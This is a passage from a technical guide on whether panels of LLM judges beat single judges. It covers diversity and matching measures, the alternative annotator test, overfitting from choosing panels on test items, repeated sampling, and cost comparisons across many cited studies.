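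| Right or wrong against the most common human label (in independent votes) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

To see how the matching measure works, take an item on which 60% of people choose label A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. If one randomly chosen person's answer serves as an estimate of that spread, its expected squared error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. With m people it is 0.54/m. If all 32 judges choose A, the panel's estimate is 100% A, and its squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. On this item the panel is worth 0.54/0.26, or about 2.1 people, although every judge gave the most popular answer. (The study averages the errors over all items before dividing.)

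The right-or-wrong measure doesn't distinguish between wrong labels, so if one judge wrongly answers B and another wrongly answers C, their errors look the same. The diversity measure treats B and C as deviations in different directions, which makes the panel look more varied.

But diversity doesn't guarantee a good match to the human answers. The measure ignores the size of each judge's deviations. It also squares the similarity between judges, so errors that cancel out count the same as errors that add up. Li and colleagues constructed two panels of four judges with the same diversity. One matched the human spread exactly, while the other had a squared error of 0.25.

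A team should therefore choose its target before it runs the panel. If it needs one label per item, the target is the majority label. If it wants the share of users who would find a reply offensive, the target is the spread of labels, and the team should report the panel's vote shares. A team that chooses the measure afterwards could describe the same panel as worth either two votes or six people.

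The diversity figures also depend on how many people label each item. With 5 human labels per item instead of 100, they fell to about 3.4, 4.4 and 4.3, because chance error in the reference shifts every judge's deviation by the same amount.

Li and colleagues estimate that adding similar judges would achieve little, since even an unlimited number would match the human spread only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people. Changing the members worked better. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and swapped out at most two. On the three ChaosNLI tasks and a set of online comments rated for toxicity, they always found swaps that raised both accuracy (by 0.1 to 1.1 points) and diversity (by 25% to 56%). The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in accuracy and took the place of models ranked 1st to 6th, which largely duplicated other members.

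They measured these gains on the same items they had used to choose the swaps, and 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. The result also didn't hold in every repeat. When six of the 32 models were replaced, the five most accurate models on the MNLI sample already formed the most accurate of all 201,376 possible five-model panels.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team may also want to know whether a judge can replace a human rater. Calderon and colleagues point out that there is no agreed score at which an LLM becomes good enough for this. Individual people don't always match the majority label either, so their test compares the model with each of them:

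1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate how well the model's label agrees with the remaining people's labels, and how well the absent person's label does.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
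4. They test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. They repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other experts on 14, one expert does on 16, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model scores 84% and the expert 86%. The 2-point gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points and is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance, so the model "wins" against this expert despite doing slightly worse. With three experts, it needs to win against two.

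To apply the test to a panel, a team can treat the combined verdict as the label of one model and test the single judge on the same items with the same raters. If the panel passes and the judge fails, that alone doesn't show that the panel is better, because their results may be just above and just below the threshold. The team should compare the panel's and the judge's shares from step 3, averaged over the raters, and report an interval for the difference. When Calderon and colleagues let all their models and prompts vote together, the vote had the highest average share on only one of five datasets. On ratings of summaries, its share was 0.66, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini with four examples in its prompt.

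The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement with a version that repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. A majority vote over three prompts to the same model passed in 83, compared with 71 to 75 for the individual prompts. On one image dataset with independently known labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

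Passing means little when the raters are poor. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Very uneven labels also cause problems. Calderon and colleagues note that on one scale, where 89% of the labels were the top mark, a model that always gave the top mark would pass their basic test. They offer a version that gives rare labels more weight. Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the raters.

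### Reporting disputed items

Raters often disagree on a large part of a dataset. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. On nearly half of them, the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. An overall accuracy figure mixes these items with clear ones, so a team should report them separately, as in this invented example:

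| | Items | Best member | Panel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | 700 | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
| Raters split | 300 | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 85.6% | 87.8% | 2.2 points |

About two thirds of the overall gain comes from the split items, where another group of raters might have produced a different label. The panel may be better at predicting the majority view. The evidence that it makes fewer clear mistakes is a 1-point gain.

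Comparing judges with humans is harder on items that split the raters. If three raters split two to one on a yes-or-no question, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that tosses a coin agrees with each rater half the time, so it appears to agree with people more than they agree with one another. Choosing items because the raters disagreed lowers the human score but not the judge's.

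He and colleagues reduced this problem by using some raters to sort the items and others to score the judge. They also put a human in the judge's place. On disputed summaries of code, the human showed the same apparent advantage over the other raters that GPT-4-turbo had shown. Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below a comparable human. Two methods that combine several LLM agents did not consistently outperform those judges.

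### Separate labels for tuning and testing

A team that uses labels to choose a panel's members, prompts, weights or threshold needs different labels to test it, because the best score in a search is partly luck. Suppose 20 panels are all exactly as accurate as the single judge, and each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear 1.9 points better than the judge. Candidate panels usually share members, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues chose each five-member panel from 3,645 candidates, so their gains in accuracy probably include some of this luck.

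A team can avoid choosing and testing a panel on the same labels by dividing its labelled items at random before it tries any panel. It uses one part to make every choice, including which single judge to use, and then scores the final panel and judge once on the other. Items that share a source document or a prompt should stay together, because otherwise the test part contains near-copies of items used for tuning. Labels from a public benchmark may already have been in the models' training data, so newly collected ones are safer. If the team changes the panel after seeing the test result, it needs new labels for the next test.

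## Which single judge the panel must beat

A panel's advantage depends on which single judge it is compared with. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models labelled 1,000 MNLI items from the ChaosNLI data. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the models individually averaged 67.5% and the best, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%. The panel gained 4.5 points over its average member but only 0.2 points, or two items, over its best. The vote was tied on 11 items, and the study broke those ties by an arbitrary rule, which could easily account for the two-item gain.

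### Five possible opponents

A win over each kind of single judge supports a different claim. The opponents are listed roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Single judge | What a panel's win shows |
|---|---|
| Average member | Combining the members is better than picking one at random |
| Customary default | Teams that use the default would get better verdicts by switching |
| Best member | The other members add something to the best one |
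| Best available judge outside the panel | The panel is better than any single judge the team could have used |
| That judge with a tuned prompt | The panel is better than a single judge that has had similar care |

On some measures, such as squared error, a panel that averages its judges' scores always does at least as well as its average member. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Suppose people give an answer a score of 3, and three judges give it 2, 4 and 5. The judges' squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. The panel's score is 3.67, with a squared error of 0.44. Majority vote has no such guarantee of accuracy. In the invented example earlier, judges that are each 80% accurate form a panel that is 74% accurate.

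The default judge is the one most teams already use, as GPT-4 was in early 2024. Beating it matters to those teams, but the default judge may have a poor prompt or be worse than the panel's average member.

The panel's best member is a natural baseline because a team that runs the panel already runs that judge. Using that judge alone would be simpler and cheaper, so the others are worth keeping only if the full panel is more reliable.

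An outside judge can be better than every panel member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three LLM judges with Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On essays by language learners, the best LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched 29.8% of the human labels exactly, and the Decider matched 51.0% in its better set-up. Some of that gap may come from how the study rounded these labels. A panel of the three LLMs could beat Gemini by 10 points and still be 11 points behind the Decider. On whole dialogues, Gemini did better, matching 56.9% to the Decider's 41.1%.

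Teams usually adjust a panel's members, combination rule and threshold before they report a result. If the single judge gets only the first prompt written for it, the comparison partly measures how much work went into each side.

### The 2024 study that popularised panels

Verga and colleagues set a panel of three smaller models, Command R from Cohere, Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, against GPT-4. In their main test, a judge saw a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Cohere's own annotators supplied the human labels. The panel used what the paper calls "max voting", which for three yes-or-no verdicts is apparently a majority vote. These are the kappas for agreement with the annotators on three sets of questions, with the last four rows calculated from the published ones:

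| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Average member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Panel minus GPT-4 | +0.136 | +0.065 | +0.037 |
| Panel minus average member | +0.027 | +0.021 | +0.027 |
| Panel minus best member | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.006 |

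This study mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, although *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* says it compared the panel with the average individual judge. The study's tables list every member, so readers can make all three comparisons. GPT-4 was the easiest opponent to beat, since it scored below the average member on all three datasets.

GPT-4's scores were strangely low. On Natural Questions, a program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer scored 0.651, above GPT-4's 0.627. *Judge or Jury* (Maurice, 2024) doubted the result for this reason and found it surprising that GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. The article comes from Atla, which had built a single large judge and acknowledged its interest in the question.

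Verga and colleagues also found the low scores odd. They suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge of the subject when it only needed to compare two answers. They tried six versions of the prompt on Natural Questions, and kappa ranged from 0.518 to 0.725. The best version told GPT-4 not to "overthink" and not to worry about whether the answer was true in the outside world. It raised kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, cutting the panel's lead by about 70%, to 0.038. Because they chose this prompt by its score on the same dataset, 0.725 may be slightly too favorable to GPT-4. Their main table shows GPT-4 with the original prompt, and they report no tuned result for the other two datasets.

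The study also had judges compare models' answers to difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The panel averaged its members' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often had no majority. Its ranking of models had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.778 with the ranking based on people's votes, compared with 0.730 for the best member, GPT-3.5, and 0.667 for GPT-4. This is the study's best result against individual members, but it rests on very few models. The published values fit a ranking of nine models, which has 36 pairs. The panel would then have put 32 pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 31 for Haiku and 30 for GPT-4.

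None of these tables gives a margin of error, so the panel's leads of 0.014 and 0.004 over its best member could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that three small models together agreed with people more than GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt, at about an eighth to a seventh of the price. That was useful in 2024, when many teams used GPT-4 by default, but it doesn't show that voting improves on the best member, and all of the models are now old. Verga and colleagues left how to choose a panel's members to later work.

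### Later tests against the best member

*SLMJury*, by Laddha and colleagues, allows the same comparison for ten panels of small models. All ten beat their average member, by 0.02 to 0.46 percentage points, but only three beat their best member, by 0.01 to 0.06 points. Those three all included the study's two most accurate judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B. The study gives a standard error of about 0.12 points for a single accuracy figure, which is twice the largest gain over a best member.

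Debate did worse than voting in the same study, scoring 0.69 to 3.29 points below the strongest participant. The gap was largest when three different models debated.

Combining judges may help weak judges more than strong ones. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had scored from 1 to 5. They then combined the judges within each of two groups. The weak group contained GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlations with the average human score were between 0.1 and 0.5. Combining them improved the result by 5 points. The strong group contained every judge with a correlation above 0.5, and combining them had no effect.

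The paper's description doesn't specify whether the 5 points are measured from the weak group's best member or its average. Either way, the weak panel would have ended up below 0.55, near the bottom of the strong group's range. A team with access to a strong judge would probably do as well using it alone. The researchers also grouped the judges by their performance on the same speeches they used to test the panels.

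Other recent comparisons are less favorable to panels. The nine-judge panel that narrowly won on MNLI lost to its best member by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.5 points on αNLI. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests judgments of how plausible statements are, a panel of five weaker judges scored 33% and its best member 47%. A panel of six stronger judges scored 9 points below its best member. Both results come from only 30 items, so the 14-point difference is about four items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took the panel's median verdict on seven datasets with ordered scales, and the median was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of them.

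These findings agree with Kim's count for models answering questions, in which a majority vote of three models rarely beat the best of the three. But in most of these findings, the best judge is the one that scored highest on the test items, which makes it look better than it is.

### Choosing the judge and the panel on separate items

Suppose three judges each have a true accuracy of 80% and their majority vote has a true accuracy of 82%. (This can happen if each pair of judges is wrong together on 10% of items and all three are wrong on 6%.) A team tests them on 200 items. Each judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points, so at least one of the three will usually score above 80% by luck. The highest of the three scores will average 81.9%. If the team calls that judge the best member and compares the panel with it, the panel's measured gain will average 0.1 points, although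 its true gain is 2 points. With 2,000 items, the measured gain would average 1.4 points.

Choosing the panel on the test items has the opposite effect. Ten judges can form 120 panels of three. If the scores varied independently, the highest of ten would exceed its true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average, and the highest of 120 by about 2.6. The panels share members, which reduces the bias, but searching through panels still gives more chances for a lucky score than searching through judges.

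A search for a better panel can easily omit the comparison with a single judge. Li and colleagues swapped members of their panels to raise accuracy and diversity, then measured the gains against the panel made up of the most accurate judges. Comparing two panels helps a team that has already decided to use one, but it doesn't show that the improved panel would beat the best single judge.

Results chosen on the test items can still be informative when they are poor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested cascades, in which a cheap judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the other items to an LLM judge. It set the confidence thresholds using the correct labels, which gave the cascades an unfair advantage, yet the largest gain over the strongest single judge was 2.7 points. A team setting thresholds in advance would probably gain less.

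Both biases disappear if the team chooses its panel and its single judge on the tuning items and compares them on the separate test items described earlier. The team should also search about as thoroughly for a single judge as for a panel. If it tries 50 panels but only one prompt for the single judge, it has not searched hard for a strong single judge, even if the final test uses new items. The team should report how many panels, judges and prompts it tried.

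### When nobody knows which judge is best

Advocates of panels, including Verga and colleagues, reply that a team starting a new task often doesn't know which judge will be best. In their tests, Haiku was the best panel member on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Command R was the best on TriviaQA, while the panel did well on all three. Choosing the best member after seeing the results favors the single judge, because a real team would have to choose beforehand.

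The best judge changes between tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on SNLI but only the third most accurate on MNLI, a nearly identical task. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4 was the best of 16 judges at deciding whether an answer was correct, but came ninth at rating conversations from MT-Bench. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models, compared with 0.57 for the best judge. But *SLMJury* tested majority votes only on right-or-wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a panel would have been safer for rating conversations.

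A fair comparison is with the single judge the team would have chosen using the information it had. Verga and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. If a team picks the panel member with the highest average kappa on any two of the datasets to use on the third, it picks Haiku every time. The panel's kappa is 0.014 higher than Haiku's on Natural Questions and 0.012 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. The panel's average advantage is small, about 0.007, again with no margin of error.

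A single judge sometimes works well across many tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Gemini was the most accurate of the three LLM judges, or tied for most accurate, on seven of nine datasets. On the other two, it trailed the best of the three by at most 4.2 points.

The best evidence for panels comes from one whose membership changes with each item. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for each of ten judges to predict when that judge's score would be close to the reference score, based on text features such as length, complexity and topic. For each new item, the system picked the judges with the highest predicted reliability and gave them more weight when averaging their scores. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing settings such as the number of members, and 20% for the final test. They repeated the procedure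 with ten random splits, which shows how much the results depend on the split.

On one task, judges rated how complete an answer was. The figures are correlations (Kendall's tau) with the reference scores on three datasets:

| Dataset | Best single judge | Plain average of ten judges | Trained panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.40 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| ASQA | 0.42 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
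| QASPER | 0.43 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.41 | 0.44 |

A different judge was best on each dataset, as the advocates say, but the plain average of all ten judges was worse than the best judge on every dataset. The trained panel did better than both, though its lead on QASPER is tiny compared with the variation between splits (0.07 to 0.08). The trained panel also led when judges rated whether answers were supported by their sources, reaching 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the plain average.

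The trained panel learned from labels for 60% of the data, while each single judge worked from a prompt without labels. A fairer comparison would use a single judge whose scores had been corrected with the same labels. For the completeness task, the researchers also created low-scoring answers by deleting sentences from complete ones. An answer's length therefore partly predicted its reference score, and length was among the features used to pick judges. Still, some of the benefit probably came from combining judges. In two tasks where the researchers varied the panel's size, using about five to eight judges per item worked better than using only the judge with the highest predicted reliability.

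A team with labels can use them to choose a single judge or to train a panel, and should compare the two. Without labels, a team can't identify the best judge or check that its panel is reliable.

### How much a single judge can improve

Soumik (2026), in a study that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the one by Thakur and colleagues, tested ways to make one judge less biased. Five models compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Soumik began with a short, basic prompt. The most successful method on MT-Bench used a longer prompt that asked the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step. It ran this prompt twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer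 is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions:

| Judge | MT-Bench, basic | MT-Bench, combined method | LLMBar, basic | LLMBar, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

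Claude gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench. The method corrected 69 of its wrong verdicts and made 23 right ones wrong. This gain and Flash's 7.5-point gain remained significant after Soumik corrected for 20 comparisons. Changes of less than about 4 or 5 points could not be detected reliably with 400 pairs.

Claude gained 11.5 points from tuning, but it started as the worst of the five judges. The score a panel must beat rose by only 5 points, from 66.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge with the basic prompt) to 71.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best after tuning). Flash had ranked fourth before tuning, so a team that picked the best judge first and then tuned its prompt would have picked Pro and gained almost nothing. The 5 points probably include some luck, because Soumik compared all the methods on the same 400 pairs.

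The same method cut Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. The way judges handle ties partly explains the drop. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but most of the judges rarely did so with the basic prompt. Flash called 17 ties out of 400 with that prompt and 65 with the combined method. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so calling a tie there is always a mistake. A team therefore has to tune a judge on items like the ones it will be used on.

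Part of the improvement needs only one call to the judge. Asking Claude to reason step by step, without reversing the order of the answers, raised its accuracy by 7.3 points on MT-Bench and 13 points on LLMBar. Sternlicht and colleagues found smaller effects when they asked judges of debate speeches to explain their scores before giving them. Most of the larger models improved slightly, while some of the smaller ones got worse.

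A small prompt change can improve a single judge more than a panel does, even when accuracy is already high. Laddha and colleagues gave judges six "personas" to see whether these would mislead them. One, called Logic, instead raised Phi-4 from 89.55% to 89.88% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 87.56% to 89.74%. Both new scores are higher than the best panel's 89.61%. The study compared the personas on the test items, and Phi-4's lead is small enough to be luck. Qwen3-4B's 2.2-point improvement is many times larger than any gain from voting in that study.

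The panel's members might improve with better prompts too, so a fair test requires tuning the prompts for both the panel and the single judge. Tuning a panel takes more work. The prompt that helped GPT-4 so much in Verga and colleagues' study barely changed Haiku's results, slightly hurt Command R and badly hurt GPT-3.5. Maurice similarly argues against juries in general because models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a team may have to write a separate one for each member.

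## Comparing at equal cost: several judges or one judge asked several times

When a team replaces one call to one judge with a panel of five different models, it gets more verdicts and gets them from different judges, so either change could explain a gain in accuracy. Asking the original judge five times (repeated sampling) only adds verdicts. It is also easier to run, because the team has one prompt to tune and one supplier to deal with. To credit the gain to having different judges, the team has to show that the panel beats one judge asked just as often or, better, one judge given the same budget.

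### Random variation and stable bias

Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces its random error but not its stable bias. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and a judge gives it 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 from call to call. The extra point is bias, and the scatter around 7 is random error. The expected squared error of an average over k calls is 1² + 1²/k, which is 2 for one call and 1.2 for five, and never falls below 1. Five different judges with the same scatter, each called once, reach 0.2 if their biases on this answer cancel. If all five score a point too high on average, they reach 1.2, the same as one judge called five times.

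Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many votes it takes to average out the random part. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's votes went against its own majority. Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of votes at random and checked how often their majority matched the 50-vote verdict:

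| | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 tasks | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy tasks | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard tasks | 15 | more than 50 |

The hard tasks are those on which at least 10% of votes went against the majority. The paper's abstract gives 15 votes for these tasks in a sentence about 95% reliability, but 15 votes corresponds to 90% reliability.

This test compares each judge with its own usual verdict, which may be wrong. Even after 50 votes each, the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, a kappa of 0.51). With so few tasks, their true rate of agreement could be about 58% to 88%. But 50 votes leave little random variation on most tasks, so much of the disagreement would probably remain with more votes. GPT-4o-mini's majority also favoured the answer labelled A on 21 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for the answer shown first, although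 GPT-4o-mini had also written the A answers and may have preferred its own work. Adding votes would not remove either preference.

Stable differences between judges can be much larger than one judge's random variation. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge's scores for the same response had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 over ten runs, depending on the quality measured. Across three different judges scoring the same response, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. These figures don't show which judge was right.

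Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for how both kinds of error affect a model's average score on a benchmark:

variance = S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers the model writes to each, and K is the number of judges, drawn from a pool of T. S is the variance between questions, G is the variance between answers to the same question, J is the variance between the judges' average scores, and R is the remaining variance. More questions and answers shrink the formula's first three terms, but only more judges shrink the last term.

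For GPT-5.2 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, S was 0.634, G 0.076, R 0.564 and J 0.339, with a pool of five judges:

| | Calls per question | Random part | Judge part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one judge | 1 | 0.016 | 0.339 | 0.355 |
| Five answers, one judge | 5 | 0.010 | 0.339 | 0.349 |
| One answer, five judges | 5 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

In the table, five calls to one judge barely reduce the variance, while one call to each of five judges removes nearly all of it. Zhu and colleagues treat the average of those same five judges as the correct score, so using all five reduces the variance from differences between judges to zero by definition. The table therefore doesn't show which method is more accurate.

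The study also shows that a panel doesn't have to use more calls than a single judge. The tested model can write five answers to each question, with each answer going to a different judge. In simulations with five judge calls per question, this rotation picked a different top model than the full panel did in 20% of runs, compared with 27% when all five judges scored one answer and 51% when one judge scored all five answers.

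### Three set-ups and four costs

To separate the effect of more calls from the effect of different models, a team can score three set-ups on the same items. In this invented example, each item has 1,500 tokens (pieces of words) of input, and each verdict has 300 tokens of output. Every judge costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

| | Judge A once | Judge A five times | Five judges once each |
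|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Calls per item | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Billed tokens per item | 1,800 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 items | $6 | $18 | $30 |
| Delay per item | 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |

The panel gains 4 points over one call to Judge A. Three of those points come from asking more often and one from using different models.

Five calls to one judge can cost less than one call to each of five judges, because some suppliers let a user request several verdicts on one input and charge for the input only once, whereas a panel of five models incurs that charge five times. For the panel's $30, Judge A could give nine verdicts per item, which might close the remaining gap. The panel is also slower, because its verdict isn't ready until the slowest model finishes.

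The repeated judge should be the one that did best on the tuning items, and its verdicts should be combined by the same rule as the panel's. It also needs a temperature above zero, since that setting controls how much a model's output varies. When Yagubyan set it to zero, the share of votes against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A judge at temperature zero mostly gives the same verdict each time, so testing repeated sampling only at that setting may underestimate how much it helps.

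In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed LLM judges screenshots of two versions of a web page and had them predict which one had done better in an experiment with real visitors. One set-up used 16 votes from Gemini 3 Flash, and the other used eight from Flash and eight from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each set-up made a prediction only when all 16 votes agreed, which happened in about a quarter of cases. Kappa was 0.310 for Flash alone and 0.337 for the mixture, a difference that could be due to chance.

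The two models tended to make the same predictions, which may explain why mixing them added so little. The kappa between their verdicts was 0.74, but their kappa with the real outcomes was only about 0.2. Pro also costs about 2.8 times as much as Flash, so the mixture cost nearly twice as much as Flash alone for the same number of votes. The reference labels were weak, since 44% of the recorded winners came from experiments without a statistically significant result.

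Using different models helped more in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where the task was to pick the right answer from several candidates. Choosing by agreement between different models beat choosing one model's most common answer by 20 points (six of 30 problems) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the lead was 2.6 points, which could be chance, but it was a significant 6.6 points when another model wrote the candidates. Results like these support the claim that using different models helps only to the extent that both methods used the same number of calls.

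### What eight calls to one judge can achieve

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested how much repetition alone can improve a judge. They used 1,753 examples from the benchmark RewardBench 2, each with a question and four answers. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and was right only if the best answer had the highest average score, with no tie. In some tests the prompt also contained a one-sentence criterion for the type of question, such as checking that each step of a mathematical argument is valid. The table shows accuracy in percent, and a cost of 1 is the cost of asking GPT-5.4 once about each answer:

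| Judge | 1 call | 3 calls | 8 calls | 8 calls with criterion | Cost of 8 calls | Cost with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 74.8 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 65.4 | 71.4 | – | 0.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | – | 82.7 | 83.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8 | 85.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

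These accuracies have margins of error of about 2 points. A panel that beat one call to GPT-5.4 by 9 points would still be slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 asked eight times. The cheaper models are even harder to beat. For about the price of one call to GPT-5.4, a team can ask GPT-5.4 mini eight times and gain 7.5 points, or ask Haiku eight times and gain 13. The criterion adds 3 points to a single GPT-5.4 call at almost no cost.

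Part of the gain from repetition comes from breaking ties, which counted as wrong. With GPT-5.4, ties fell from 20.4% of examples with one call to 4.5% with eight, because averages of several scores are less likely to be equal. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 82% with one call and 84% with eight, so repetition would have added only 2 points. With coin tosses, it would probably have added more than that, since some ties must have been between two worse answers. A panel that averages its members' scores breaks ties in the same way, so part of its lead over one call might have nothing to do with differences between its members.

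The closest thing to a panel in this study was a blend of scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, each asked eight times. Lail and Markham tuned the blend on 80% of the examples, and it scored 80.2% (±4.2 points) on the remaining 340 or so. GPT-5.4 alone, asked eight times, scored 81.5% on the full set and cost less.

All the judges in these tests had their reasoning mode switched off. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may vary less from call to call, and would then gain less from repetition. The gain also depended on temperature. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 gained 9.8 points over one call at a temperature of 1, but 4.6 points at a temperature of zero.

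### Three copies of a cheap model against one costly judge

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had judges look for wrong steps in long solutions to mathematics problems. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, each listed the steps they considered wrong. In one version, a fourth call checked and merged the lists (consolidation). In the other, the copies argued under a moderator until they agreed or ran out of new arguments (deliberation). The comparison was with one call per solution to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 solutions in which people had labelled every step:

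| | Opus 4.6, one call | Three copies, consolidation | Three copies, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Tokens | 4.2 million | 14.3 million | 31.9 million |
| Cost | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, so it is low if either is low. The paper gives no intervals for the two set-ups with three copies. Its other panels had margins of error of about 3 points, so deliberation's lead over Opus is probably not due to chance. Each copy alone scored between 67.3 and 69.3.

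This is good evidence that a cheap system can beat one call to an expensive model. The copies used far more tokens than Opus, so the saving comes from the lower price per token. Output from gpt-oss-120b cost $0.62 per million tokens, compared with $25 for Opus.

GPT-5.4 was a stronger single judge than Opus, however. One call to it scored 83.9 ± 2.8, slightly above the three copies. Wang and colleagues don't report its cost, but at the prices Lail and Markham list, it would have been about $47 if GPT-5.4 used as many tokens as Opus. The order was the same on a second benchmark, DeltaBench, with 61.8 for GPT-5.4, 61.5 for the deliberating copies and 58.4 for Opus.

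The result doesn't support a claim about diverse judges, because asking three copies of one model is repeated sampling. The paper argues for juries on the grounds that models from different families have different blind spots, but it used the copies to test whether that diversity was necessary and concluded that it wasn't. A deliberating panel of five different open models, including gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.8, no better than the three copies. The other four models were much weaker, scoring 50.6 to 58.6 alone, so this doesn't prove that diversity is useless. A better test would compare three copies of one model with three different models of about the same strength.

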